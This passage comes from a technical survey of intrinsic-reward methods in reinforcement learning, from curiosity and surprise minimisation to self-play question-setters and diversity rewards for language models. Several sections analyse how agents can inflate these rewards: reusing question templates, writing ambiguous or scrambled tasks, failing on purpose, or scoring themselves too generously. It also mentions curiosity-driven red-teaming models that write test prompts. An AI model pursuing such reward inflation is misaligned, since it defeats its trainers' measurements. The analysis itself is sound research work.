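Raising σ̂² shrinks the first term, so the network can reduce its loss by marking an outcome as unpredictable. The second term keeps it from marking every outcome this way. For an average squared error of e, the loss is lowest when σ̂² = e/λ. When λ and η both equal 1, the subtraction on average cancels the error from pure noise.

The settings in most of the experiments subtract more than that. In a simple grid world, λ was 0.1, so the variance estimate should settle at ten times the error. The researchers replaced negative rewards there with zero. In the two video games, λ was 1 and η was 2, which gives the agent a mildly negative reward for noise. Subtracting too much is safer where noise is the main danger, but it also removes reward from places that mix noise with something learnable.

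The method did well against noise that the agent could trigger. In grid worlds of four and six rooms, one action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Ordinary prediction-error agents then visited far fewer states, while agents that subtracted the estimated noise were almost unaffected. In the two video games with the photograph action, the method beat pixel prediction error, inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation. Without that action, inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation did better than the method. The method predicted raw pixels in these games, which is a weak basis for curiosity.

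An agent of this kind can still earn reward from noise that its variance estimate doesn't yet account for. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, which is where an explorer most needs them. The network could also make the opposite mistake and attribute an early error to noise when more training would have removed it.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

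Jarrett and colleagues start from the example of an agent that bets a die will show six and loses. The agent couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterwards it can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and the loss then follows from the rules. An agent that doesn't know the rules can't explain the loss even in hindsight. Jarrett and colleagues therefore base the reward on how badly the agent explains outcomes after seeing them.

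A generator network looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z. Another network, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the outcome from the state, the action and z. The reward is

r = (1/λ) · reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action

Here λ sets the balance between the terms. If reconstruction error were the only term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent no reason to explore. The second term penalizes such copying. z can contain the roll of a die without raising this term, because the roll doesn't depend on the bet. But the reconstructor has to learn whether the bet wins, since that does depend on the bet.

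Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if λ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the true dynamics and the agent's model. The reward reaches zero when the networks fit the world perfectly. Ordinary prediction error also stays above this divergence, but it never falls to zero in a random world.

They added hindsight to *BYOL-Explore*, the method whose world model predicts an older copy of its own features. In the small maze, the original version got stuck watching the drifting blocks, and when doing nothing produced random pixels, it kept doing nothing. The hindsight version explored as well with this noise as without it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, the original made no progress without a task reward. The hindsight version explored most of the rooms,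 and it matched the original when actions weren't sticky. These comparisons used three runs each, and a broader test on ten games used only one.

The agent is rewarded for noise until the generator learns to encode the noise in z, and the agent took slightly longer to adapt in the maze with random pixels. If the noise were too complex to encode in the 256 numbers in z, the reward would presumably be permanent.

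Their results on *Bank Heist* are hard to compare with those of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Jarrett and colleagues used the game score to measure exploration, and found that the original agent scored badly and the hindsight agent much better. Mavor-Parker and colleagues, using a different algorithm, found that a trapped agent scored well and that removing the trap improved coverage but lowered the score. The hindsight agent's higher score therefore doesn't establish that it explored more, though it may well have.

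### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Learning progress is an older response to noise, but the obvious way to measure it is to retest an old copy of the model on every observation. Hou and colleagues instead train a second network g to predict how large the previous model's error would have been:

r = g(observation, action) − log(current squared error)

The network g learns from a queue of recent errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. For pure noise, g's prediction soon matches the current error on average, so the reward averages zero. A single frame of static can give a small positive reward if it lies close to the model's guess, but a frame farther from it gives a negative reward of about the same size.

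Because the reward uses logarithms, it measures proportional improvement. Halving an error earns about 0.69, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.008 to 0.004. The agent may therefore keep refining predictions that are already good enough for any practical purpose.

Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. Assuming simple Gaussian noise, they prove only that the information gain is at most a constant times the reward, and that either is zero only when the other is. An agent that gains information therefore always earns some reward, but it could still earn a large reward for a small gain.

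The progress reward was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, an experiment that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had also used. An image of a 0 is followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The reward from the noise-subtraction method took about 400 steps to do so. Until then it was higher for the random pairs, so an agent would have favoured them.

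In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents rewarded for progress visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing produced a random photograph. Both results were the best of any method tested. Without noise, agents given a bonus for distance from earlier states in the same episode did slightly better, visiting 1,276 states against about 1,269 for agents rewarded for progress.

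The harm is clearer in a modified version of *MountainCar*, a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of an observation.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | With triggered noise | Relative drop |
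|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but disagreement, inverse-dynamics features and two episodic bonuses that the table omits all had higher coverage without noise. With noise, learning progress had higher coverage than disagreement, but the difference is within the variation between the five runs of each method. Coverage with inverse-dynamics features fell from among the best to the worst, as the argument about triggered noise would predict.

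Subtracting estimated noise did much worse here than in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid worlds. The environments differ, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones, so a ranking from any one of these papers deserves some caution.

All three remedies try to separate what an agent can learn from what it can't, but none separates useful knowledge from useless knowledge. Suppose the television in the maze showed thousands of different card tricks, each predictable after a few viewings. The agent would still learn by watching, and could earn rewards for a long time without looking for the goal.

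### A predictor whose weights never change

The rewards discussed so far use learned models that keep training while the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues instead freeze the model's weights before exploration begins. They use a sequence model, broadly the same kind of network as a language model, and train it in advance on many environments with randomly chosen actions. Its predictions are then used to reward an exploring agent. The frozen model still learns "in context", meaning that its predictions improve as more observations enter its input.

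Their main reward asks how much an observation helps to predict everything that comes after it in the episode. The frozen model predicts each later observation twice, once with the observation in its input and once with that observation masked:

r = sum over later steps of [log probability with the observation − log probability without it]

A frame of static earns no reward because it doesn't help predict later frames, but an observation that reveals a hidden rule improves many later predictions.

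Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, report that Elmoznino and colleagues showed this to work only when actions do not change the environment. That roughly describes the setting of the positive results, but the original claim is narrower. The proofs that the reward approaches information gain, and all three experiments, cover outcomes that depend on the action and the hidden rules but not on the current state. For example, an agent might run a series of separate laboratory tests on one material, where its choice of test affects what it sees but no test changes the result of the next.

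Elsewhere, an observation can help to predict the next one without teaching the agent anything about the rules. Suppose a button moves the agent to one of 32 squares at random, where it stays until it presses the button again. The agent already knows this, so it has nothing to learn about the rules. But a model needs 5 bits to encode the next observation if it isn't given the square where the agent landed, and none if it is, so the reward is 5 bits. By alternating between pressing the button and waiting one step, the agent can collect 5 bits every two steps forever. This is the noisy television problem again, except that each random observation has to last one extra step.

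Elmoznino and colleagues prove that such errors are unavoidable in general. For any reward computed from finitely many of the frozen model's predictions, there is an environment, with both randomness and a state that carries over, in which the average reward differs from the information gain. The proof uses a switch that flips with an unknown probability and constructs two sets of beliefs about that probability. Both sets make the same predictions for as many steps as the reward takes into account, so the average reward is the same under both, but the expected information gain differs.

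This result shows that the measurement is biased, but not that agents trained on it must fail. Elmoznino and colleagues ran no experiments in such environments, and they regard their reward as the best available approximation there. The bias comes from chance events whose effects persist, not from changes to the environment alone. In their formula, the extra term vanishes if the rules and the action fully determine the next state, so an agent could rearrange a deterministic world without receiving any false reward from this source.

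A related reward compares the model's predictions of an observation before and after learning from it. The frozen model can't generally compute this, because it would have to return to the earlier state with its new knowledge. If states don't matter, it can instead predict the result of repeating the same action. In that setting, the information gain is at least the average masking reward and at most the average of this related reward.

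The experiments also show that freezing the predictor doesn't remove the attraction of noise. In one experiment, agents chose where to measure an unknown function on a square with noisy and quiet areas arranged like a checkerboard. Agents rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas. Their reward rose during training while their knowledge of the function got worse, and they ended up doing worse than a random policy. Agents with either progress reward did about as well as agents trained directly on the evaluation score.

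The same thing happened in *Mastermind*, where the agent has to work out a secret colour code. Rewarding surprise led to nearly optimal play when feedback was reliable. When one colour in each game produced random feedback, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while the progress rewards remained effective.

A frozen model also cannot correct its mistakes. It was trained on random actions, but a policy that maximises reward may visit situations that random actions seldom reach. Elmoznino and colleagues show that a surprise reward includes the model's own error, so the agent seeks out whatever the model predicts badly. With a progress reward, errors common to both predictions cancel. Training the model alongside the policy might repair its mistakes, but the reward would again change over time.

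### Rewarding the absence of surprise

Reversing the sign of the reward removes the attraction of static. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for familiar states:

r = log p(s)

where p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has already seen in the current episode. The reward for watching the random box is −1 bit per lamp on average. The reward for watching a lamp that is always lit approaches zero, the highest value possible in this example. But so does the reward for watching a lamp that is always dark, and an agent that could switch off every lamp in the building would have no reason to do anything else. This is the dark-room problem. The agent reduces surprise by finding a place where nothing happens.

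The problem first arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory holds that living things act to keep surprise low, which seems to imply that animals should shut themselves in dark rooms. Friston and other defenders reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal with built-in expectations of food, warmth and company would find an empty room very surprising, and more so as it got hungry.

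This reply works for an agent with suitable expectations, but something has to supply them. Evolution could do this for an animal, and the designer would do it for a machine. Giving a machine an expectation such as "I am usually well fed" is much like giving it a task reward for finding food.

Berseth and colleagues rely on environments that are disruptive even when the agent does nothing, rather than building in such expectations. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows. In a *Doom* scenario, enemies keep appearing and throwing fireballs. A simulated robot stands near a cliff or on a moving platform. The agents learned to play *Tetris* and *Doom*, keep the robot from falling and escape from pursuers in a maze, all without a task reward. An agent that seeks novelty has less reason to learn anything in these environments, since it can find novelty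 by watching things go wrong around it.

An agent sometimes has to plan ahead to keep surprise low. In the maze, the doors to a safe room appear in different places each time, so the agent has to pass through unfamiliar views to reach somewhere predictable. Each state also becomes more familiar when the agent visits it, so Berseth and colleagues give the policy the parameters of p and the number of states seen so far as inputs, much as Creus Castanyer and Romoff do with visit counts. When Berseth's group used a learned image representation that continued to train across episodes, the reward was no longer strictly stationary, but performance still improved.

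They chose these environments because they were unstable, and acknowledge that in a static one the agent may find a trivial solution. To tell unstable environments from static ones, they propose comparing the variety of states reached by a random policy, a surprise-minimising policy and a novelty-seeking policy. If the random policy reaches hardly more variety than the surprise-minimising one, the environment is stable and low surprise is not evidence of skill.

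The test depends on what the agent can do as well as on its environment. *Tetris* is unstable for a player who can only move and turn the blocks. With a pause button, the player could freeze the board after the first block and earn nearly the highest possible reward for the rest of the game.

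## How competence rewards are computed and how they can be inflated

Unlike the rewards described so far, which depend on what an agent observes, competence rewards depend on what it can do, such as reach a goal, get better at reaching it, choose among many outcomes or behave in recognisably different ways. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic arrangement as two levels of decision, one that picks a goal and one that picks actions to reach it. The reward measures how far the agent got towards the goal. Watching television static earns nothing under such a reward, unless the agent has made watching it a goal. But the agent can raise its score by making the test easier as well as by getting better.

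### Easy goals

The simplest competence reward is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. If the same reward also trains the part that picks goals, the best choice is a goal the agent has already reached. A robot arm that can choose any target in the room will learn to choose the spot where its gripper already is.

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) separates the reward for achieving goals from the rule for choosing them. A simulated arm faces two cubes, and its goals fall into groups: reach a point, push a cube to a point, lift a cube to a point, and stack one cube on the other. The policy receives 0 when it satisfies the current goal and −1 when it doesn't. A separate rule, not the policy, chooses a group and then draws a goal from it at random. The rule scores groups only by changes in the arm's success, so a group the arm has mastered adds nothing to the score.

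Language models may favour easy goals even when no reward encourages them to. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model set its own programming tasks over many runs, with no further training. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect squares. The paper attributes these choices to how common such tasks are in training data. The model also solved them very well, so a reward for success would presumably have led it to choose them more often.

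### Competence progress

Colas and colleagues set aside about one episode in ten for self-tests, in which the arm tries a random goal without exploratory noise. Its competence C in a group is the share of successes in the last *l* tests, and its progress is

progress = C(now) − C(*l* tests ago)

The rule then divides practice among the N groups:

share of group i = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |progress of i| / (sum of |progress| over all groups)

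If four groups have progress of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and ε is 0.2, they get 65%, 25%, 5% and 5% of the practice. The ε term makes the arm occasionally retry goals that were too hard before. Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, a group also gets more practice when the arm is getting worse at it, which helps counter forgetting. Baranes and Oudeyer had already applied Kaplan and Oudeyer's idea of learning progress to choosing goals, and Forestier and Oudeyer had applied it to choosing groups of goals.

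Measured progress can come from luck. Suppose one goal is to guess a coin toss and *l* is 10. The true success rate is always 0.5, but the measured rates for two sets of ten guesses differ by 0.18 on average, so the average absolute progress stays at that level however long the agent trains. With 100 guesses per set, it is about 0.06. This is a competence version of the noisy TV. Colas and colleagues tested their method against a different distraction, cubes the arm couldn't reach. Impossible goals like these are easier to ignore than coin tosses, because a success rate that stays near zero hardly fluctuates.

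### Failing in order to improve

An agent can also create progress by getting worse first. Suppose its success rate at a goal goes from 0.9 to 0.2 and back to 0.9. What it earns depends on how the rule treats losses:

| Rule | Fall to 0.2 | Return to 0.9 | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Absolute change | +0.7 | +0.7 | 1.4 |
| Gains only | 0 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gains above the previous best | 0 | 0 | 0 |

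The learning-progress rewards in the previous sections, including that of Hou and colleagues, are signed, so gains and losses cancel over a cycle. Colas and colleagues use the absolute value of the change, as do Forestier and Oudeyer. *RetroAgent*, a system for language-model agents described at the end of this section, counts only gains above a previous best.

*CURIOUS* uses absolute change, which looks like the worst choice in the table, only to direct practice. The policy's own reward is for success, so a lapse reduces that reward and brings nothing except more training on the goal. Deliberate failure can become worthwhile if the designer adds progress to the policy's reward and the training method gives credit across many episodes. An agent with no task reward then loses no reward by failing, but for other agents the lost task reward can outweigh the bonus. If a cycle has ten episodes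 at each success rate and every success earns 1 point from the task, the lapse loses 7 points and yields a bonus of 0.7 under the gains-only rule, so it increases total reward only if the bonus has a weight above 10.

There is little evidence of agents forgetting skills and relearning them for reward. Justesen and Risi's *Doom* agent abandoned a goal it had mastered, but they didn't observe a full cycle of forgetting and relearning. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) gives the closest report. In it, a language model answers a question, argues against its own answer, then judges the argument and answers again. Training only on the correctness of the final answer increasingly led models to give up correct answers and then recover them, although that reward neither favours nor discourages doing so. The finding concerns corrections within a single question, so it doesn't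 show that an agent would let a skill lapse in order to relearn it.

Under the reward that Abbasloo and Cheng propose, a model gains nothing by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. A correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer earns 1 point, or 2 if both the first answer and the answer proposed in the counter-argument were wrong. A correct ruling earns 0.4. A model that is wrong and then recovers would therefore get 2.4 points, the same as one that is right throughout, and recovery is never certain. Without the point for the first answer, the model that is right throughout would get only 1.4.

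### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will observe, whether or not it does so. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it for a single step as

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the next observation S′, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. If each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. An agent at a junction with four exits has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent in a sealed box has none. The definition extends to sequences of several actions.

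Randomness doesn't raise this score. If a button switches a television to a random channel, the agent controls only whether to press it, so the score is at most 1 bit however many channels there are. A keypad that reliably selects any of 32 channels scores 5 bits, more than the junction. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore prefer to stand next to the keypad. It wouldn't have to press any keys, because the score depends on what the agent could do.

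Salge and colleagues put such agents in a world of movable blocks, similar to *Minecraft*. Agents with different bodies left behind recognisably different structures, and agents facing a hazard first made themselves safe and then made more of the world accessible. These are sensible ways to gain options, but the formula weights an escape route and a television channel equally if the agent can tell the outcomes apart. Salge and colleagues present it as a strength that the measure needs no task, but this also means that the measure contains no information about which options matter.

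### Skills that differ by a twitch

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, reward an agent for having skills that an observer can tell apart. At the start of an episode, the algorithm gives the policy a random skill number z. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent reaches and guesses which number it was. In bits, the reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

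where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true number and p is the probability of drawing it. With 16 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 4 bits if it is certain. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump without any task reward.

Sixteen ways of running earn 4 bits, but so do sixteen poses that differ by one degree at the elbow, if the discriminator can see the difference. Once it is certain, the agent has no reason to move further. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) identifies this weakness in earlier methods based on mutual information, which tend to prefer static skills with little variation in state. Its remedy replaces the skill number with a direction z and rewards movement in that direction:

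r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Here φ is a learned map of the states. The Lipschitz constraint on the right keeps two states from being farther apart on the map than they actually are. A twitch therefore stays small on the map, and the agent has to move far to earn a large reward. In simulated locomotion and robotic manipulation, the method produced more dynamic and more varied skills than earlier methods did.

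The constraint doesn't determine which movements are useful, and it depends on how the designer measures distance. If the state records an elbow's angle in degrees instead of full turns, the same movement counts for 360 times as much, and waving an arm may earn more reward than crossing the room.

### Paying a model to write questions

In self-play for language models, one model writes questions and another learns by answering them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start both from the same base model. The solver answers each new mathematics question ten times, and the question-setter's main reward is

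r = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, with the most common answer as the label (a later section covers this majority-vote training). After that, the two models take turns.

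The formula is based on the idea that a solver learns most from questions it gets right about half the time. But p measures agreement, not correctness. For example, the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 4 could be 8 if each number doubles or 7 if the gaps grow by one. If the solver gives each answer five times, the question-setter earns the full reward of 1, the same as for a clear but difficult problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that this reward measures only how confused the solver is.

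The labels got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues checked them against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, from Gemini. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles:

| Iteration | Labels correct (GPT-4o check) | Labels correct (Gemini check) | Labels correct, one shared model | Maths score, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 |
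| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 |

The shared model did worse throughout, and its maths score fell after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline, because the models began to decline at different levels of label accuracy. Their smallest model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model in the table improved until fewer than half of its labels were correct.

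They also gave successive sets of questions to one fixed solver, whose accuracy fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third. They take this as evidence that the questions became harder. Faulty questions would also lower accuracy, since a solver can't reliably match the reference answer to a question that has no single answer.

### Faulty and repeated questions

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to check the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds of *R-Zero*. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had faults such as missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

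Huang and colleagues expected the agreement filter to remove many bad questions, since very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. In the fifth round it did the opposite, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid. A likely reason is that the filter also discards questions on which the solver's answers mostly agree, and many of those are well posed.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the faulty questions did any harm. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first solver averaged 46.5 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the second averaged 49.9. This is strong evidence that faulty questions contribute to the decline, though there may be other causes.

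A question-setter can inflate its reward by reusing a problem that earns high reward and changing the names and numbers. In a sample from the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. The penalty for repetition compares wording, so it missed many of the repeats. It split the most common type into 22 groups, and because the penalty depends on group size, each question lost little reward.

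Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is faulty. If more than half of the solver's replies are "invalid", the question-setter gets a negative reward. Otherwise it earns the usual reward for disagreement, but only if the original base model finds no question of the same type among eight others from the batch. A question passes this check about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch is of its type, and about 6% of the time if 30% is. After ten rounds, R-Quest's solver scored 5.8 points above the base model, while *R-Zero*'s scored 11.6 points below it.

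Training now depends on outside data, because GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels that taught the solver to recognise faults. The question-setter can also still earn reward from faults that the solver doesn't notice. Punishing bad questions can backfire too. In one experiment in *Search Self-play* (2025), where a model writes questions for a search agent, penalties led the question-setter to stop producing valid questions. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because the solver was overfitting to a pool of old questions.

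*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers, one of which is a different model. This should help when a single solver is confidently wrong, and it raised the average on three competition-level benchmarks by 1.3 points over *R-Zero*. But an ambiguous question can produce disagreement among three solvers as easily as among ten answers from one solver. The disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during the only round in the study, which could mean that the questions became either better or vaguer.

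### Questions with checkable answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use programming tasks, where running the code gives the correct answer. In one type of task, the model writes a program and an input, and then has to predict the output. Python checks that the program runs without error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. An ambiguous question can't pass, and the solver never trains on a majority vote. With s as the solver's success rate over several attempts, the question-setter's reward is

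r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

This reward differs from *R-Zero*'s in the difficulty it favours, as well as in the source of the answers. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty. A very hard task risks earning nothing, however, because every attempt may fail. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when each attempt has roughly a one in four chance of success.

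A question-setter could get close to this maximum without teaching anything. Suppose it writes a program that scrambles its input in a way the solver can't follow and then prints A, B, C or D. The program is valid and deterministic, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. The reward stays near 0.65 until the solver learns to follow the scrambling, at which point the question-setter can scramble more. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes the general problem. A question-setter with enough freedom to set the solver's chance of success has a dominant strategy, one that earns the best possible reward whatever the solver does.

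Despite that possibility, training a 7-billion-parameter coding model with this method raised its average on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The shape of the reward may matter less than the theory suggests. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced the reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, as in *R-Zero*, validation accuracy fell by only 2%.

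Other systems take their answers from different outside sources. *SPICE* (2025) also rewards a 50% success rate, but the question-setter has to extract the answer from a document. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) labels questions about videos by running programs. Majority votes would have given the wrong label in 52.5% of its 7,420 groups of answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option, so requiring more agreement wouldn't have caught those errors. Checking answers protects the solver from learning falsehoods, but it can still end up practising on pointless tasks that have correct answers.

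### Self-assessed progress in RetroAgent

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reward a language-model agent for progress that it assesses itself. After each attempt at a task, the model reviews what it did and gives a score φ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed. The intrinsic reward is

r = max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved. The environment determines success, and Φ never falls. If the agent has reached a success rate of 0.9, a complete success earns a bonus of at most 0.1, both before and after a lapse, so failing on purpose can't restore the bonus.

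Φ counts only complete successes, while φ includes partial progress. Suppose a shopping agent always finds the right product but never buys it. Φ stays at 0, and if the agent scores each attempt at 0.5, it gets a bonus of 0.5 every time. For a task the agent never completes, the reward therefore keeps favouring repeated partial behaviour, although Zhang and colleagues say that it encourages improvement instead. Their use of GRPO limits this problem, since attempts with equal rewards have no advantage over one another and the model learns nothing from them. But an attempt that the model scores too generously would still gain an advantage over the others.

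Their most detailed tests use WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The success rates are averages over three runs:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with task reward only | 66.9% |
| The same, with discounted returns | 74.7% |
| Discounted returns and gains in actual success | 75.0% |
| Discounted returns and gains in self-assessed progress | 79.7% |
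| Full system, untrained self-assessment | 78.9% |
| Full system, trained self-assessment | 82.3% |

The full system also stores written lessons from past attempts and retrieves them for similar tasks. Using self-assessed progress did 4.7 points better than using actual success, but the difference is quite uncertain because there were only three runs and the standard deviation was about 3 points for each. The comparison also changes both who does the scoring and whether partial progress counts. Testing a partial score from the environment would show which change helped.

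Discounting alone accounts for 7.8 points of the improvement. In the published formula, every step of an attempt receives the full reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards after discounting. With γ = 0.9, a 15-step attempt has a return of 7.9 times its reward, compared with 4.1 times for a 5-step attempt. Taken literally, the formula gives the agent a reason to take longer to succeed, and this incentive is unrelated to how the agent assesses itself.

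The untrained self-assessments became less accurate as the agent improved, even though the model was told whether each attempt had succeeded. Training kept the predictions of success or failure accurate. The model earns a reward for getting these right, but no comparable reward for getting φ right. The formula also multiplies the prediction reward by the task reward. If a failed task earns zero, correctly predicting failure earns nothing, so a model loses nothing by always predicting success. Its predictions would also become more accurate as the agent succeeded more often.

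## Novelty and diversity rewards computed from a model's own text

In *R-Zero*, the penalty for similarly worded questions missed many repeats because the question-setter could change the names and numbers. Systems that reward a language model for varied answers also have difficulty telling when two texts really differ. Designers usually add these rewards because reinforcement learning makes a good answer more probable once the model has found it, so ten attempts at a question may produce nearly the same text.

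Some of these rewards compare a text with everything the model has written so far in training, and others compare it only with other answers to the same question. A reward can also measure how low a probability the model assigned to the answer, without comparing it with other texts.

### Overlapping phrases and embeddings

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts, divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat sat on the rug" contain ten two-word runs, six of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.6. Replacing the second sentence with "A feline was resting upon a carpet" raises distinct-2 to its maximum of 1, although the meaning has hardly changed.

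BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much a text's n-grams overlap with those of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means the model is repeating itself. Like distinct-n, it doesn't detect paraphrases.

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

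Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, use both kinds of measure to train a model that writes test prompts for another model. Their novelty rewards for a prompt x are

r₁(x) = −Σ self-BLEU(x, X, n), summed over several values of n

r₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over every x′ in X

where X is the set of prompts the model has written so far in training and φ(x) is the embedding of x. A repeated prompt earns less than it did the first time, as with visit counts.

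Neither reward requires the text to make sense. A string of random letters shares no n-grams with earlier prompts, so it earns the highest possible self-BLEU reward. Hong and colleagues therefore subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a pretrained model. The penalty is large for gibberish but much smaller for fluent but irrelevant sentences, because only the change of subject is improbable under that model.

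### Two clusters that look diverse

A simple way to score the diversity of a group of answers is to average the distances between all pairs of their embeddings. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, object that a model can score well on this average with a few widely separated clusters of near-identical answers. Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), puts the similarities of k answers into a k × k matrix L and scores the group by its determinant. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for identical ones. For more answers, it is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. The box is flat, with zero volume, if any embedding is a combination of the others.

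Suppose a model gives four answers that form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0 between answers from different pairs. If distance is 1 minus similarity, two of the six distances are 0.01 and four are 1, so the average is 0.67. The determinant of the similarity matrix is (1 − 0.99²)², or about 0.0004. If instead every two answers have a similarity of 0.4, the average distance falls to 0.60, but the determinant rises to 0.48, about 1,200 times as large.

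Chen and colleagues want to add the logarithm of the determinant to the reward, but this plunges towards minus infinity when two answers are nearly identical, which destabilises training. They therefore add the identity matrix I to L first:

| Four answers | Average distance | det(L) | ln det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 1.61 |
| Two near-identical pairs | 0.67 | 0.0004 | 2.21 |
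| All moderately different | 0.60 | 0.48 | 2.57 |
| All at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 |

The order is still right in the last column, but the gap between the pairs and the moderately different answers has shrunk to 0.36. The version that trains stably therefore deters clustering much less than the raw determinant does.

Each answer receives its quality score plus a bonus for what it adds to the diversity of the group:

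reward of answer i = rᵢ + α · ln [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

Here L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i, and α sets the weight of diversity. With α = 1, each answer in the two pairs earns a bonus of 0.41, and each of the moderately different answers earns 0.60. An answer earns the maximum bonus, 0.69, when its embedding is at right angles to all the others.

### A hundred travel recommendations

To compare the measures, Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. They then sampled 100 recommendations from each trained version:

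| Training reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

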